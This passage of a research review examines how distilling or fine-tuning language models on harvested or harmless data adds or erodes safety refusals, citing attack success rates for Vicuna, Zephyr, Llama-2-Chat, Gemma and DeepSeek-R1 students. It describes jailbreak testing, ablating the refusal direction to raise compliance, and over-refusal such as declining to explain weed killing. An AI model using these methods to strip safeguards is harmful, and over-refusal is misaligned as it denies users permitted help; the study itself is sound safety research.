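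Vicuna and Zephyr started from different base models, so the refusals that one dataset kept and the other lost may not explain the whole gap between them. Mazeika and colleagues tested Vicuna 1.5, which was built on Llama 2 rather than the original LLaMA. If Llama 2's base models were already cautious, Vicuna's low rate would have little to do with ShareGPT.

The ShareGPT conversations probably taught Vicuna to refuse. The base Llama-2-7B complied with most of the harmful instructions that Qi and colleagues gave it. Microsoft's Orca 2 also started from Llama 2, and its developers did not explicitly consider safety when training it. Its attack success rate on plain requests was two to three times Vicuna's.

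Zephyr's starting model can't explain all of its result either. Mistral's own instruct model came from the same family and had an ASR of 46.0% on plain requests, although its developers took no specific safety measures. But on requests with context, both models had an ASR of 86%, so whatever Mistral's model had learned about refusing gave it no advantage over Zephyr there.

Mistral 7B trained on UltraChat could refuse most plain harmful requests if its training also taught refusal, as a variant of Zephyr shows. Mazeika and colleagues trained the base model on UltraChat again, but added a pool of 180 harmful test cases, which attack software kept rewriting to make the model comply. They trained the model to answer these with one fixed refusal and to give less probability to the harmful answer. Its ASR on plain requests was 1.0%, compared with Zephyr's 83.0%, but on requests with context it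 was 48%. The variant also scored 6.0 on MT-Bench, below the 7.34 that Tunstall and colleagues reported for Zephyr.

The preference stage is the harder confound to remove because the HarmBench team tested only the finished Zephyr, not the model after SFT. Another pair of models suggests that preference training can have a large effect. Starling 7B is a version of the chatbot OpenChat 3.5 trained further with a reward for helpfulness and harmlessness. Its ASR on plain requests was 65.0%, compared with 50.5% for a slightly different release of OpenChat. If preference training raised the ASR even when the reward included harmlessness, it could easily have done so for Zephyr, whose developers aimed only for helpfulness. It is therefore impossible to tell how much of Zephyr's 83% ASR came from the missing refusals and how much from the later training.

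Vicuna learned ChatGPT's answers to obvious requests without much of its resistance to jailbreaks. When Mazeika and colleagues wrapped the plain requests in human-written jailbreaks, Vicuna's ASR rose to about 47% for both sizes, compared with 25.9% for the June version of ChatGPT and 2.7% for the November version. People's choice of which conversations to share may have contributed, since someone who posts a jailbreak online is more likely to post one that worked.

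### Adding refusals in measured amounts

Comparisons between released models always involve several differences at once. Bianchi and colleagues avoided most of them by changing only the number of safety examples. They took 2,000 questions that people had written to provoke a chatbot into harmful answers, and had GPT-3.5-turbo rewrite them as instructions and write safe answers, most of which were refusals. The safety examples were therefore also harvested from a teacher. They added between 100 and 2,000 of these to the 20,000 Alpaca examples and trained LLaMA 7B, LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B, another base model, on each mixture. They made up to four passes through the data using low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged.

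The results were very similar for the three models. Those for LLaMA 7B were as follows, with helpfulness measured by how often ChatGPT preferred the student's answer to one from an older OpenAI model:

| Safety examples added | Share of training data | Preferred for helpfulness | Reported effect on refusals and harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 30.2% | 44 of 50 answers to malicious instructions unsafe |
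| 100 | 0.5% | 31.2% | harmfulness starts to fall |
| 300 | 1.5% | 31.8% | continues to fall |
| 500 | 2.4% | 34.2% | substantially lower, with a score of 1.22 |
| 1,000 | 4.8% | 30.8% | substantially lower |
| 1,500 | 7.0% | 33.5% | low, with growing over-refusal |
| 2,000 | 9.1% | 33.0% | low, but over half of XSTest answers overcautious |

The harmfulness score comes from a model that the researchers trained on human ratings from 0 to 4. Because they trained it only on conversations in which people were trying to provoke harm, it also gave high scores to harmless answers. The researchers found the same pattern with a second version, trained with helpful examples added, and with OpenAI's moderation tool. The direction of the result is therefore fairly reliable, though the exact scores are not.

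Adding safety examples barely changed the students' scores on three standard benchmarks, and their helpfulness scores moved up and down with no trend. But it did lead to over-refusal. On 50 prompts from an early version of XSTest, the student with 2,000 safety examples gave an overcautious answer more than half the time. It might refuse to say how to kill weeds, for example. The researchers suspected that the data lacked examples of harmless requests that sound dangerous. Without those, a student can reduce its training loss by refusing any request that contains an alarming word.

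Just 100 safety examples in a training set of 20,100 had an effect, partly because the Alpaca examples contained very few harmful requests with compliant answers. Adding safety examples increased the number of refusals in the training data but hardly changed the refusal rate among harmful prompts, which was high however many were added. The student only had to learn that one recognisable kind of prompt gets a different kind of answer.

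A partly cleaned chat log is much less favourable. If a log contains 5,000 refusals and 5,000 compliant answers to similar borderline requests, a filter that misses one refusal in twenty leaves 250 refusals. That number is in the range that worked for Bianchi and colleagues, but here there are 20 compliant answers for every refusal. The two datasets would have similar numbers of refusals but would probably produce very different students. The answers to other prompts of the same kind therefore matter as well as the number of refusals.

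Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) used even fewer safety examples in *LIMA*. They trained LLaMA 65B on 1,000 prompts and answers, nearly all written by people. The dataset is a useful second data point, although it was not harvested from a teacher. Thirteen of the prompts, or 1.3%, were toxic or malicious, and the researchers carefully wrote answers that refused all or part of the request and explained why.

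LIMA answered 24 of 30 sensitive test prompts safely, including six of the ten with malicious intent. It sometimes refused outright, for instance when asked for a celebrity's address, but it did worse when the bad intent was only implied. Six out of ten is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%, and the researchers reported no score for a version trained without the 13 refusal examples. A handful of refusals may therefore do some good, but it is equally plausible that so few aren't enough.

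### Number, variety or wording

The number of refusals seems to matter least once a dataset has a few hundred that nothing else in it contradicts. In Bianchi and colleagues' experiment, the first 500 to 1,000 examples gave most of the benefit, and later ones mainly added over-refusal. By this standard, ShareGPT had plenty of refusals. If only one in a hundred of the 50,000 conversations that Gudibande and colleagues used contained a safety refusal, the dataset would have had 500.

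The variety of the prompts also had a clear effect. Bianchi and colleagues had made their training instructions by rewriting questions, turning one about how to break into a house, for example, into an order to write a guide to doing so. They also trained students on the original questions, keeping the content and number of examples the same. Students that had seen only questions complied more often with malicious instructions, whereas an even mixture of questions and instructions worked about as well as instructions alone. The refusals of students trained only on questions evidently depended partly on how a request was phrased.

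LIMA's trouble with implied intent and the rise in the HarmBench variant's ASR from 1.0% on plain requests to 48% on requests with context may be further gaps of this kind. In both cases the student refused well when a harmful request was blunt but poorly when it was less obvious. A real chat log may leave fewer such gaps than a purpose-built safety set, since it contains harmful requests in many styles, along with harmless ones that merely sound bad. It may also reduce over-refusal, because the student sees the teacher answer the harmless ones.

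There is less evidence about the wording of the refusals. The HarmBench variant learned from a single fixed refusal, so a student doesn't need varied wording to learn to turn down plain requests. Evasive wording can still do damage. Bianchi and colleagues tested MPT-7B-Chat, whose training data included Anthropic conversations in which the assistant often dodges a harmful question. MPT-7B-Chat also dodged, saying that it hadn't understood and asking the user to rephrase. Its harmfulness score was 1.65, compared with 1.22 for LLaMA trained with 500 safety examples. The two models differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to wording, but the evasive phrases clearly came from the training data.

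Koala, another 2023 chatbot, shows that including safety-related data does not guarantee a safe model. Its developers included adversarial prompts from ShareGPT and the same Anthropic collection to make it safer, but Mazeika and colleagues measured an ASR on plain requests of 49.5% for the 7B version and 29.5% for the 13B version, well above Vicuna's. This may be partly because Koala started from the original LLaMA. The Anthropic answers may also have contributed, since Bianchi and colleagues found that many of them never properly refuse.

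Of the three factors, the variety of prompts has the strongest experimental support, and the number of refusals matters mainly when there are few of them. None of the 2023 experiments varied the wording of refusals while holding everything else fixed.

### What later work changed

The idea that a small amount of good safety data goes a long way has held up. *STAR-1* (2025) applied it to models that write out their reasoning, using a safety dataset of about 1,000 examples. Qi and colleagues later showed how much of a chatbot's refusal behaviour depends on its first few words, which lends support to the finding that students copy style first. It also makes Vicuna's safety look less impressive, because a student can learn to say "I'm sorry, but" to an obvious request long before it learns to resist a disguised one.

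Raw conversations with newer teacher models are a less dependable source of refusals. At the rates Kireyev counted on two different sites, a log of 50,000 answers would contain about 5,000 refusals if they came from GPT-3.5-turbo and 950 if they came from GPT-4.1-mini. Only some of those refusals would concern safety, so a developer who kept every answer from an ordinary chat log today could still end up with few safety refusals.

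The experiments of 2023 mostly measured how well students learn to refuse, because a base model trained on Alpaca had hardly any refusals to lose. Researchers have since trained instruct models on Alpaca and other harmless data to measure how easily they stop refusing.

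## Distilling harmless data into students that already refuse

Training an instruct student on harmless data can remove some of its refusals. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) gave the first well-known demonstration. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo separately on Alpaca, whose answers were harvested, and on Dolly, a set of about 15,000 instructions and answers that people wrote. Each run made one pass through the dataset, using the officially recommended settings for Llama and OpenAI's fine-tuning service for GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-4 then scored the students' answers to 330 harmful instructions, and the researchers counted only the top score of 5 as harmful.

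| Student | Training data | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |

These are large rises, but they leave Llama-2-7B-Chat far below its base version's 68.6%, so the student kept most of its safety training. Dolly did nearly as much damage as Alpaca, even though no AI model wrote Dolly's answers. The loss is therefore a general effect of further training, including training on harvested data.

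Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made the damage worse, but extra passes through the data did not always. In every run, requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning got more harmful answers than other kinds of requests.

Estimates of the damage vary widely. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that as few as 100 harmless examples raised the ASR of some models from near zero to as much as 85.7%. Examples picked at random did about as much damage as those chosen because they conflicted most or least with safety training. The model the paper examined most closely was safety-trained on a dataset called Align-10k, which is probably much lighter training than a commercial instruct model gets. *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports only modest damage from ordinary harmless data, and more when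 the data answered harmless requests that the student tended to refuse. A harvester could collect such examples by accident, by using a teacher that over-refuses less than the student does.

### Three students and their larger teachers

Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, ran the most detailed test of distillation on harmless data. They paired instruct models from three families: LLaMA (an 8-billion-parameter teacher and a 3-billion-parameter student), Gemma (9 and 2 billion) and Qwen (7 and 3 billion). Each student made eight passes through 11,435 Dolly examples, with low-rank adaptation. The loss mixed two goals equally:

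$$L=(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{SFT}}+\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\left(p_{\text{teacher}}\,\|\,q_\theta\right),\qquad \alpha=0.5$$

The first part is the usual SFT loss on Dolly's human answers. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the student and teacher give every next token the same probability, and grows when the student gives a low probability to tokens to which the teacher gives a high probability. This is logit-based distillation with some SFT added.

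The team also varied the prompt template, the text that surrounds each request. Instruct models normally read conversations in a chat template, which uses special markers to show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. The team trained one version of each student with these markers and another on the same examples in a non-chat template, with plain headings for the instruction and the response. They then tested the safety of both versions in the chat template, because that is how people would normally use them.

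The evaluation used four benchmarks. AdvBench has 520 blunt harmful instructions, and another 200 harmful prompts came from JailbreakBench. SORRY-Bench covers 44 kinds of request, including milder ones such as asking for medical or legal advice. For HarmBench, another model wrote five prompts for each of 320 harmful behaviours, so the HarmBench rates are not comparable with those for Vicuna and Zephyr.

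| Student | Distillation | AdvBench | JailbreakBench | SORRY-Bench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | none | 3.0% | 7.3% | 26.7% | 12.2% |
| LLaMA | non-chat | 3.1% | 6.0% | 27.4% | 29.8% |
| LLaMA | chat | 5.0% | 8.8% | 30.9% | 39.8% |
| Gemma | none | 0.0% | 1.5% | 16.0% | 11.6% |
| Gemma | non-chat | 0.0% | 1.5% | 19.2% | 14.3% |
| Gemma | chat | 4.0% | 6.5% | 51.4% | 19.6% |
| Qwen | none | 0.0% | 2.8% | 36.3% | 17.7% |
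| Qwen | non-chat | 1.1% | 3.3% | 34.9% | 17.8% |
| Qwen | chat | 5.9% | 11.0% | 41.0% | 30.8% |

All three students became less safe on all four tests after distillation with the chat template, but they still refused most blunt requests. Gemma's ASR rose by 35 points on SORRY-Bench but only to 4% on AdvBench. A small general shift towards answering would have this effect, because it would first change the answers to requests that the student had only just refused. Some of that shift may be welcome, since a student that answers more readily should also refuse fewer harmless requests, but Budathoki and colleagues did not measure this.

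A student's initial attack success rate (ASR) predicted its final ASR well only when training used the non-chat template. With the chat template, Gemma went from the safest student on SORRY-Bench to the least safe. This is evidence against the prediction that an instruct student's initial safety would largely determine its final safety.

LLaMA's HarmBench ASR with the chat template rose to 39.8% after distillation, but a rise to about 26% is probably a fairer estimate. When the team repeated the distillation with two other versions of the teacher loss, the ASR was 26.6% and 26.4% with the chat template. With the non-chat template it was 12.6% and 12.5%, almost the same as before distillation.

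### Matching templates

Budathoki and colleagues conclude that the student's template is the main driver of the damage. To test this, they gave the student and the teacher different templates. The results for the two largest effects were as follows:

| Student's template | Teacher's template | LLaMA, HarmBench | Gemma, SORRY-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| before distillation | – | 12.2% | 16.0% |
| non-chat | non-chat | 29.8% | 19.2% |
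| non-chat | chat | 11.4% | 16.9% |
| chat | non-chat | 13.4% | 18.3% |
| chat | chat | 39.8% | 51.4% |

These figures don't support the conclusion that the student's template is the main driver, because the effect also depends on the teacher's template. ASR rose sharply only when both models used the chat template. When only the student used it, ASR rose by just one or two points.

A teacher with a different template may even have protected the student. When Gemma trained on Dolly's answers in the chat template without a teacher, its ASR on SORRY-Bench reached 53.2%. Adding a non-chat teacher to the same training lowered it to 18.3%. The teacher's probabilities may have kept the student close to its original behaviour. These students may instead have learned little from the training, but the team published no usefulness scores to check this.

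A student's measured safety also depends on whether the test uses the same prompt format as training. Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and tested it on 400 direct harmful requests. When they used one chat template for both training and testing, the attack success rate (ASR) rose from 4.8% to 46.4%. When they removed the chat markers from the training data but kept them in the test, the ASR was 11.0%. But when they tested this second student without the markers, as it had been trained, its ASR was 57.5%, compared with 16.3% before training.

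The non-chat students that Budathoki and colleagues trained also lost much of their advantage in tests without chat markers. On HarmBench, Gemma's non-chat version had an ASR of 34.8%, higher than the chat version's 27.6%. On SORRY-Bench, Qwen's non-chat version had an ASR of 57.7%, against 54.1% for its chat version. Gemma's non-chat version was still much safer than its chat version on SORRY-Bench, at 41.0% against 71.5%, but the untrained Gemma's ASR was only 19.9%.

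Non-chat training therefore seems to leave much of the damage in a format that the main tests did not use. This still helps a company that runs its own chatbot and controls the format of every conversation. It gives much less protection if a developer releases the student's weights, because anyone who downloads them can leave out the markers.

Budathoki and colleagues also tried mixing the two templates in the training data. They measured usefulness by how much the students' answers overlapped with reference answers.

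| Share of examples in chat template | LLaMA, SORRY-Bench | LLaMA, HarmBench | LLaMA, usefulness | Gemma, SORRY-Bench | Gemma, HarmBench | Gemma, usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 27.4% | 29.8% | 24.8 | 19.2% | 14.3% | 23.6 |
| 50% | 28.2% | 23.1% | 28.6 | 38.9% | 16.9% | 29.6 |
| 80% | 29.9% | 24.5% | 28.7 | 44.4% | 18.5% | 30.2 |
| 100% | 30.9% | 39.8% | 29.0 | 51.4% | 19.6% | 30.2 |

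Putting half the examples in the chat template was enough for about 90% of the gain in usefulness. For Gemma, it also brought about 60% of the added harm on SORRY-Bench. According to the paper, mixing never brought the ASR below the pure non-chat level, but LLaMA's HarmBench score fell from 29.8% to 23.1%, which is another reason to doubt the 29.8% figure.

### What happened to the refusal direction

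Budathoki and colleagues then measured how far distillation had moved the refusal direction. They recomputed the direction for each student from its average activations on harmful prompts from SORRY-Bench and harmless ones from Dolly. They compared it with the original student's direction by cosine similarity, where 1 means no change. They also measured the gap between the two averages along the direction, which equals the length of their difference before scaling.

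| Student | Similarity after chat | Similarity after non-chat | Gap before | Gap after chat | Gap after non-chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.53 | 0.99 | 369 | 176 | 356 |
| LLaMA | 0.75 | 0.97 | 20.4 | 18.5 | 20.9 |
| Qwen | 0.54 | 0.99 | 118 | 83 | 111 |

The chat students' directions turned a long way, while the non-chat students' directions barely moved. This is evidence that harmless training can reach the mechanism behind refusals, but it is weakened because the harmless prompts used in the measurement came from Dolly, the training dataset. The chat students had learned to answer Dolly prompts in exactly the format that the team used for the measurement. Their activations on those prompts could have changed a lot while their activations on harmful prompts stayed much the same, and that alone would have turned the computed direction. Repeating the measurement with harmless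 prompts from another source would settle this.

The size of the shift is also a poor predictor of the harm. LLaMA had the largest rise on HarmBench, even though its direction turned least and its gap shrank by only 9%. A smaller gap doesn't necessarily make harmful and harmless prompts harder to tell apart, because that also depends on how widely the activations spread around each average.

Direct interventions gave clearer evidence, although the team used only 40 harmful prompts. Removing the refusal direction from the chat students raised the ASR from 25.0% to 62.5% for Gemma and from 20.0% to 55.0% for Qwen, so the direction must still have been producing many refusals after distillation. LLaMA's ASR fell from 35.0% to 20.0%, but nine of its 40 answers had become repetitive or off-topic, and the judge did not count those as harmful. Adding the original direction to the non-chat students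 lowered the ASR of all three. The obvious next step is to add it to the chat students and see whether it restores the refusals they lost.

Guo and colleagues' results suggest that the refusal signal can survive training largely intact but be outweighed by a stronger tendency to comply. They retrained a safety-trained model on 100 Alpaca examples and estimated which first words it favoured at each layer. On harmful prompts, refusal words still gained strength through the middle and late layers, but words that begin a compliant answer gained strength earlier and ended up higher. When the researchers swapped activations between the original and retrained models, the final layer had the most influence on whether a refusal or a compliant opening prevailed.

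That would explain why such damage is often easy to reverse. Supplying a fixed, refusal-style opening cut the ASR by 50% with no further training. In another of Lyu and colleagues' experiments, a student's ASR was 36.3% with a plain chat template but 2.5% when the test included a standing instruction to be safe. In these cases, harmless training seems to have made the students less likely to refuse while leaving much of their ability to recognise harmful requests intact.

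### From human answers and logits to harvested text

Dolly's human-written answers and the use of logits make the students of Budathoki and colleagues different from one trained on text from a closed API. A comparison with SFT alone gives some idea of how much the logits mattered. The published SFT scores need sorting first, because several of those for AdvBench and JailbreakBench are evidently fractions printed among percentages. One is 0.04% on JailbreakBench, yet a single harmful answer to one of 200 prompts, averaged over two runs, would already give 0.25%. The SORRY-Bench and HarmBench scores for SFT with the chat template look sound:

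| Student, chat template | SORRY-Bench, SFT only | SORRY-Bench, with teacher | HarmBench, SFT only | HarmBench, with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 28.7% | 30.9% | 22.5% | 39.8% |
| Gemma | 53.2% | 51.4% | 13.3% | 19.6% |
| Qwen | 41.7% | 41.0% | 31.9% | 30.8% |

Much of the damage therefore occurs even without teacher probabilities. The teacher clearly added to the damage only on HarmBench, for LLaMA and Gemma, and the added damage for LLaMA shrinks to about four points under the other versions of the loss.

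The teachers may also have lost some of their own refusals before distillation, since one table in the paper describes them as fine-tuned. In a separate test, SFT on Dolly with the chat template raised the ASR of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma on SORRY-Bench from 12.1% to 46.4%. A student that copied such a teacher's probabilities would have learned from a model that was less safe than it had been before fine-tuning.

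An anonymous submission to ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, compared logit-based distillation with training on text alone. According to the summary by Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, both methods made students less safe, and logit-based distillation did more damage, by 50%. The summary does not specify whether this is a relative increase or a difference in percentage points. The submission attributes the extra damage to greater uncertainty about individual tokens on safety tests and to unexpected drift in meaning.

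A teacher's probabilities can contain information about refusals that its text leaves out, but they contain very little of it on harmless prompts. For example, a teacher asked which percussion instruments are easy to learn gives almost no probability to a refusal. The extra detail in its probabilities concerns style and content, and matching it more closely could move the student further from its original behaviour, which might explain that result. If the submission is right, results from logit-based distillation would tend to overstate the damage from harvested text.

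There is also direct evidence from harvested text. Training on Alpaca, which contains an OpenAI model's answers but no logits, raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's ASR to 16.1%. Lyu and colleagues trained the same student on OpenOrca, a public set of answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Its ASR on their 400 direct requests rose from 2.8% to 36.3%, although it reached only 2.1% on AdvBench. This was a single run, but the setup is very close to ordinary harvesting. In *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, Jahan and Sun (2025) trained a student on a medical model's harmless answers. The student gave unsafe replies to 86% of 50 handwritten prompts, compared with 46% before training and 66% for the teacher.

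The training method could matter as much as the source of the text. Guo and colleagues found that low-rank adaptation reduced the early loss of refusals, but that this protection weakened as the dataset grew. A developer who updates all of a student's parameters on a large harvested dataset could therefore see more damage than Budathoki and colleagues did.

There is good evidence that harmless harvested text can weaken an instruct student's refusals. The size of the effect is much less certain, since it depends on the student, the training settings and the test. For older chat models of about 7 billion parameters, harmful compliance typically seems to rise by 10 to 35 points on a demanding test, and by much less on blunt requests.

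### What a run with refusals would show

Budathoki and colleagues did not distil a student on the same data with some refusals included, so their results don't show how much of the damage came from the lack of refusals. A good control would add a few hundred harmful prompts with the teacher's refusals to Dolly, and another run would add the same number of harmless examples to allow for the change in the amount of data. If only the refusals brought the ASR back to its starting level, their absence would be enough to explain why nothing prevented the loss. If the ASR stayed high, something else about the training would have to be responsible.

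Two earlier experiments come fairly close, both using refusals that Bianchi and colleagues had collected. Qi and colleagues added them to Alpaca and trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on the mixture:

| Refusals added to Alpaca | ASR |
|---|---|
| before any training | 5.5% |
| 0 | 31.8% |
| 250 | 21.8% |
| 500 | 19.7% |
| 1,000 | 22.1% |

The first 250 refusals removed 10 of the 26 points of damage, and adding more made no clear difference. Qi and colleagues suggest that the original model was safer because it had learned from human feedback, whereas the added refusals were only examples to copy. On this evidence, missing refusals would account for less than half of the damage.

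Lyu and colleagues got a much better result when they added 2,483 refusals to GSM8K. With a plain chat template in both training and testing, Llama-2-7B-Chat's ASR on direct requests was 11.0% without the refusals and 0.3% with them. Before fine-tuning, it was 2.8%. Refusals made up about 5% of the examples the student saw, compared with at most 2% in the Alpaca mixtures. The refused requests also closely resembled the test prompts in style.

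The refusals helped much less with an unfamiliar kind of request. Lyu and colleagues had GPT-4 write prompts that begin like a school mathematics problem and end by asking for a post that encourages dangerous behaviour, then tested the student on 100 of them. It gave harmful answers to 4% before training, 22% after training on GSM8K alone, and 14% after training on GSM8K with refusals added. The added examples may have taught the student to refuse one kind of harmful request without restoring its tendency to refuse others. A control experiment for distillation would therefore need to test the student on harmful prompts unlike those in its training data. Otherwise, it could overstate the importance of the missing refusals.

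## The DeepSeek-R1 distilled models

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released six student models that it had trained on about 800,000 examples, far more than any of those experiments used. Most of the examples were long reasoning traces. DeepSeek distilled its own model, R1, so it had full access to the teacher and didn't need to scrape an API. If the data contained few refusals, that was because of what DeepSeek chose to include.

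The distilled models were very good at mathematics for their size. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, solved 28.9% of the problems in a 2024 American school competition, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o.

### What the 800,000 examples contained

The company's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), breaks the data down by subject. The last column follows from its counts and average lengths.

| Subject | Examples | Average tokens | Share of examples | Share of all tokens |
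|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 395,285 | 6,094 | 49% | 56% |
| Code | 211,129 | 7,436 | 26% | 36% |
| Science | 10,124 | 4,929 | 1% | 1% |
| Logic | 10,395 | 2,739 | 1% | 1% |
| General | 177,812 | 1,420 | 22% | 6% |

The training data has no safety category. For the reasoning subjects, DeepSeek sampled several answers to each prompt and kept only the correct ones, which would discard any refusal. The general examples include creative writing, role-play and translation. DeepSeek took some of them from the training data of an earlier chatbot, DeepSeek-V3, and those could well include refusals. If one general example in a hundred were a refusal, the students would have seen about 1,800, but the paper gives no count.

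The reasoning examples also came from a version of R1 that had not yet had its safety training. R1 went through two rounds of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training rewards the good ones. The first round rewarded correct reasoning and consistent use of one language, and DeepSeek collected the examples after it ended and before the second began. Training rewarded safe answers only at the end of the second round, using a scoring model that DeepSeek had trained on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe.

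R1 trained on the same 800,000 examples before its second round of reinforcement learning. The distilled models received only supervised fine-tuning, with two or three passes through the data.

Five of the six students started as base models. The 1.5B and 7B students came from versions of Qwen2.5 specialised in mathematics, the 14B and 32B students from ordinary Qwen2.5 models, and the 8B student from Llama 3.1. The 70B student started as an instruct model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, so it is the only one that clearly had safety training to lose. For the others, it makes more sense to ask how much they learned to refuse.

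### Safety tests in English

In *SAFECHAIN*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested R1 and all six students on 310 plain harmful requests from the StrongReject benchmark and 250 jailbreak prompts from another benchmark, WildJailbreak. They evaluated the reasoning traces as well as the final answers using Llama-Guard, a safety classifier that had agreed with human labels on 88% of 272 responses.

| Model | Starting model | Unsafe, plain requests | Unsafe, jailbreaks | Unsafe, plain requests, empty trace |
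|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | maths base | 80.8% | 51.2% | 4.8% |
| 7B | maths base | 63.6% | 50.4% | 0.3% |
| 8B | base | 53.4% | 51.2% | 0.3% |
| 14B | base | 57.2% | 45.2% | 0.3% |
| 32B | base | 49.5% | 42.8% | 0.3% |
| 70B | instruct | 44.7% | 32.8% | 0.3% |
| R1 | base | 15.3% | 37.2% | – |

The students that started as base models gave unsafe responses to about half or more of the plain requests, as one would expect if their data taught them little about refusing. The 70B student, which started as an instruct model, was the safest of the six. Its starting point may not be the only reason, because it was also the largest and DeepSeek trained it at a fifth of the 1.5B student's initial learning rate.

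Jiang and colleagues compared the 70B student's responses with those of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to see what the student had lost. They took 350 pairs that Llama-Guard had flagged and asked GPT-4o which response was safer. The instruct model won 45.7% of the time, and the remaining pairs were ties or wins for the student. Against the Llama base model, the student won 76.6% of pairs. Distillation seems to have removed only part of the instruct model's safety training.

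*The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) also found that a distilled R1 model was less safe than the safety-trained model it was fine-tuned from. It adds that models with stronger reasoning can do more harm when they answer an unsafe question.

### Safety tests in Chinese

Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*, got more mixed results. They used CHiSafetyBench, a Chinese benchmark whose refusal task covers discrimination and "violation of values", a category that includes promoting violence or terrorism. The published percentages are consistent with a set of 463 questions. They measured how often a model refused, how often it gave responsible guidance, and how often its answer was harmful. Each cell in the table gives the figure for an instruct model from the student's family, followed by the figure for the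 student.

| Student | Refused | Responsible | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 59.0% → 59.0% | 49.2% → 47.1% | 15.8% → 7.1% |
| Qwen 7B | 64.1% → 60.5% | 62.2% → 49.0% | 7.1% → 3.0% |
| Llama 8B | 60.7% → 59.4% | 44.7% → 50.8% | 3.7% → 3.0% |
| Qwen 14B | 63.9% → 59.4% | 63.7% → 50.5% | 0.0% → 1.3% |
| Qwen 32B | 63.7% → 62.9% | 63.3% → 52.7% | 0.0% → 0.9% |
| Llama 70B | 52.5% → 55.1% | 50.3% → 53.8% | 6.9% → 3.5% |
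| Average | 60.7% → 59.4% | 55.6% → 50.7% | 5.6% → 3.1% |

The 32B student was generally the best of the six, with the most refusals and the fewest harmful answers. The 1.5B student was the worst on responsibility and harm. On average, the students refused slightly less and gave less responsible guidance, but they gave fewer harmful answers. Some of these changes are tiny; the 14B student's rise in harm, for example, comes from six answers.

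All six students refused fewer of the questions about discrimination than the instruct models did, but five of the six refused more of the questions about values, so the average change in refusals was small.

Zhang and colleagues list instruct models as the starting point for all six students, but DeepSeek lists base models for five. The results for those five therefore compare DeepSeek's training with the training that Alibaba or Meta gave a similar base model, rather than comparing the same model before and after distillation. This is useful to someone choosing between the two, but it is little help in determining what distillation removed.

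Only the 70B pair is a proper comparison, and there the student did better on all three measures. For the same pair, GPT-4o had more often judged the instruct model safer. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the Chinese text in DeepSeek's data made up for Llama's limited training in Chinese. If so, the student may have become better at understanding Chinese questions but less cautious in English.

### Why the tests disagree

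Results for R1 itself vary even more. *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025), an earlier paper by the same Chinese team, found no harmful answers from R1, but it also cites a test by Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania in which every prompt drew one. The DeepSeek figures below are for the model without the external filter that DeepSeek adds in its own service.

| Test of R1 | Prompts | Judge | Harmful |
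|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco and Pennsylvania, HarmBench | 50 | – | 100% |
| DeepSeek, own questions with jailbreaks | – | GPT-4o | 85.9% |
| DeepSeek, HarmBench, trace visible | – | GPT-4o | 65% |
| DeepSeek, HarmBench, trace hidden | – | GPT-4o | 42% |
| Jiang and colleagues, WildJailbreak | 250 | Llama-Guard | 37.2% |
| DeepSeek, own questions | 1,120 | GPT-4o | 25.2% |
| Jiang and colleagues, StrongReject | 310 | Llama-Guard | 15.3% |
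| Zhang and colleagues, CHiSafetyBench | 463 | – | 0% |

Differences in subject matter explain some of the spread. DeepSeek attributes its poor HarmBench score to copyright prompts, such as requests for song lyrics, which have little to do with fraud or weapons. The Chinese refusal task is largely about discrimination, and an answer on that subject can be unhelpful or tactless without counting as harmful.

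The choice of categories also affects the measured safety. On the Chinese task, the students refused about 59% of questions and gave harmful answers to 3%, so more than a third of their responses were neither refusals nor harmful. A strict judge choosing only between "safe" and "unsafe" could label many of those responses unsafe.

The measured harmful rate also depends heavily on whether the judge reads the reasoning trace. Hiding the trace lowered R1's rate on HarmBench from 65% to 42%, with no change to the model. A company that shows users only the final answer could fairly quote the lower figure, but anyone who downloads the model can read the trace too.

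### Harmful traces before safe answers

Jiang and colleagues also used Llama-Guard to rate the safety of traces and answers separately, pooling the responses of the six students and R1. On the plain requests, 57% of traces and 37% of answers were unsafe. An unsafe trace led to a safe answer in 22% of responses, while a safe trace led to an unsafe answer in fewer than 2%.

The training data may explain this. Nearly all the traces in DeepSeek's data start solving the problem straight away, as is normal for equations and programming tasks. A student that treats a harmful request the same way may list methods and materials before the point where a refusal would normally come. The final answer starts afresh, giving the model another chance to refuse. DeepSeek's safety training scored R1's trace along with its answer, but the students had no such training.

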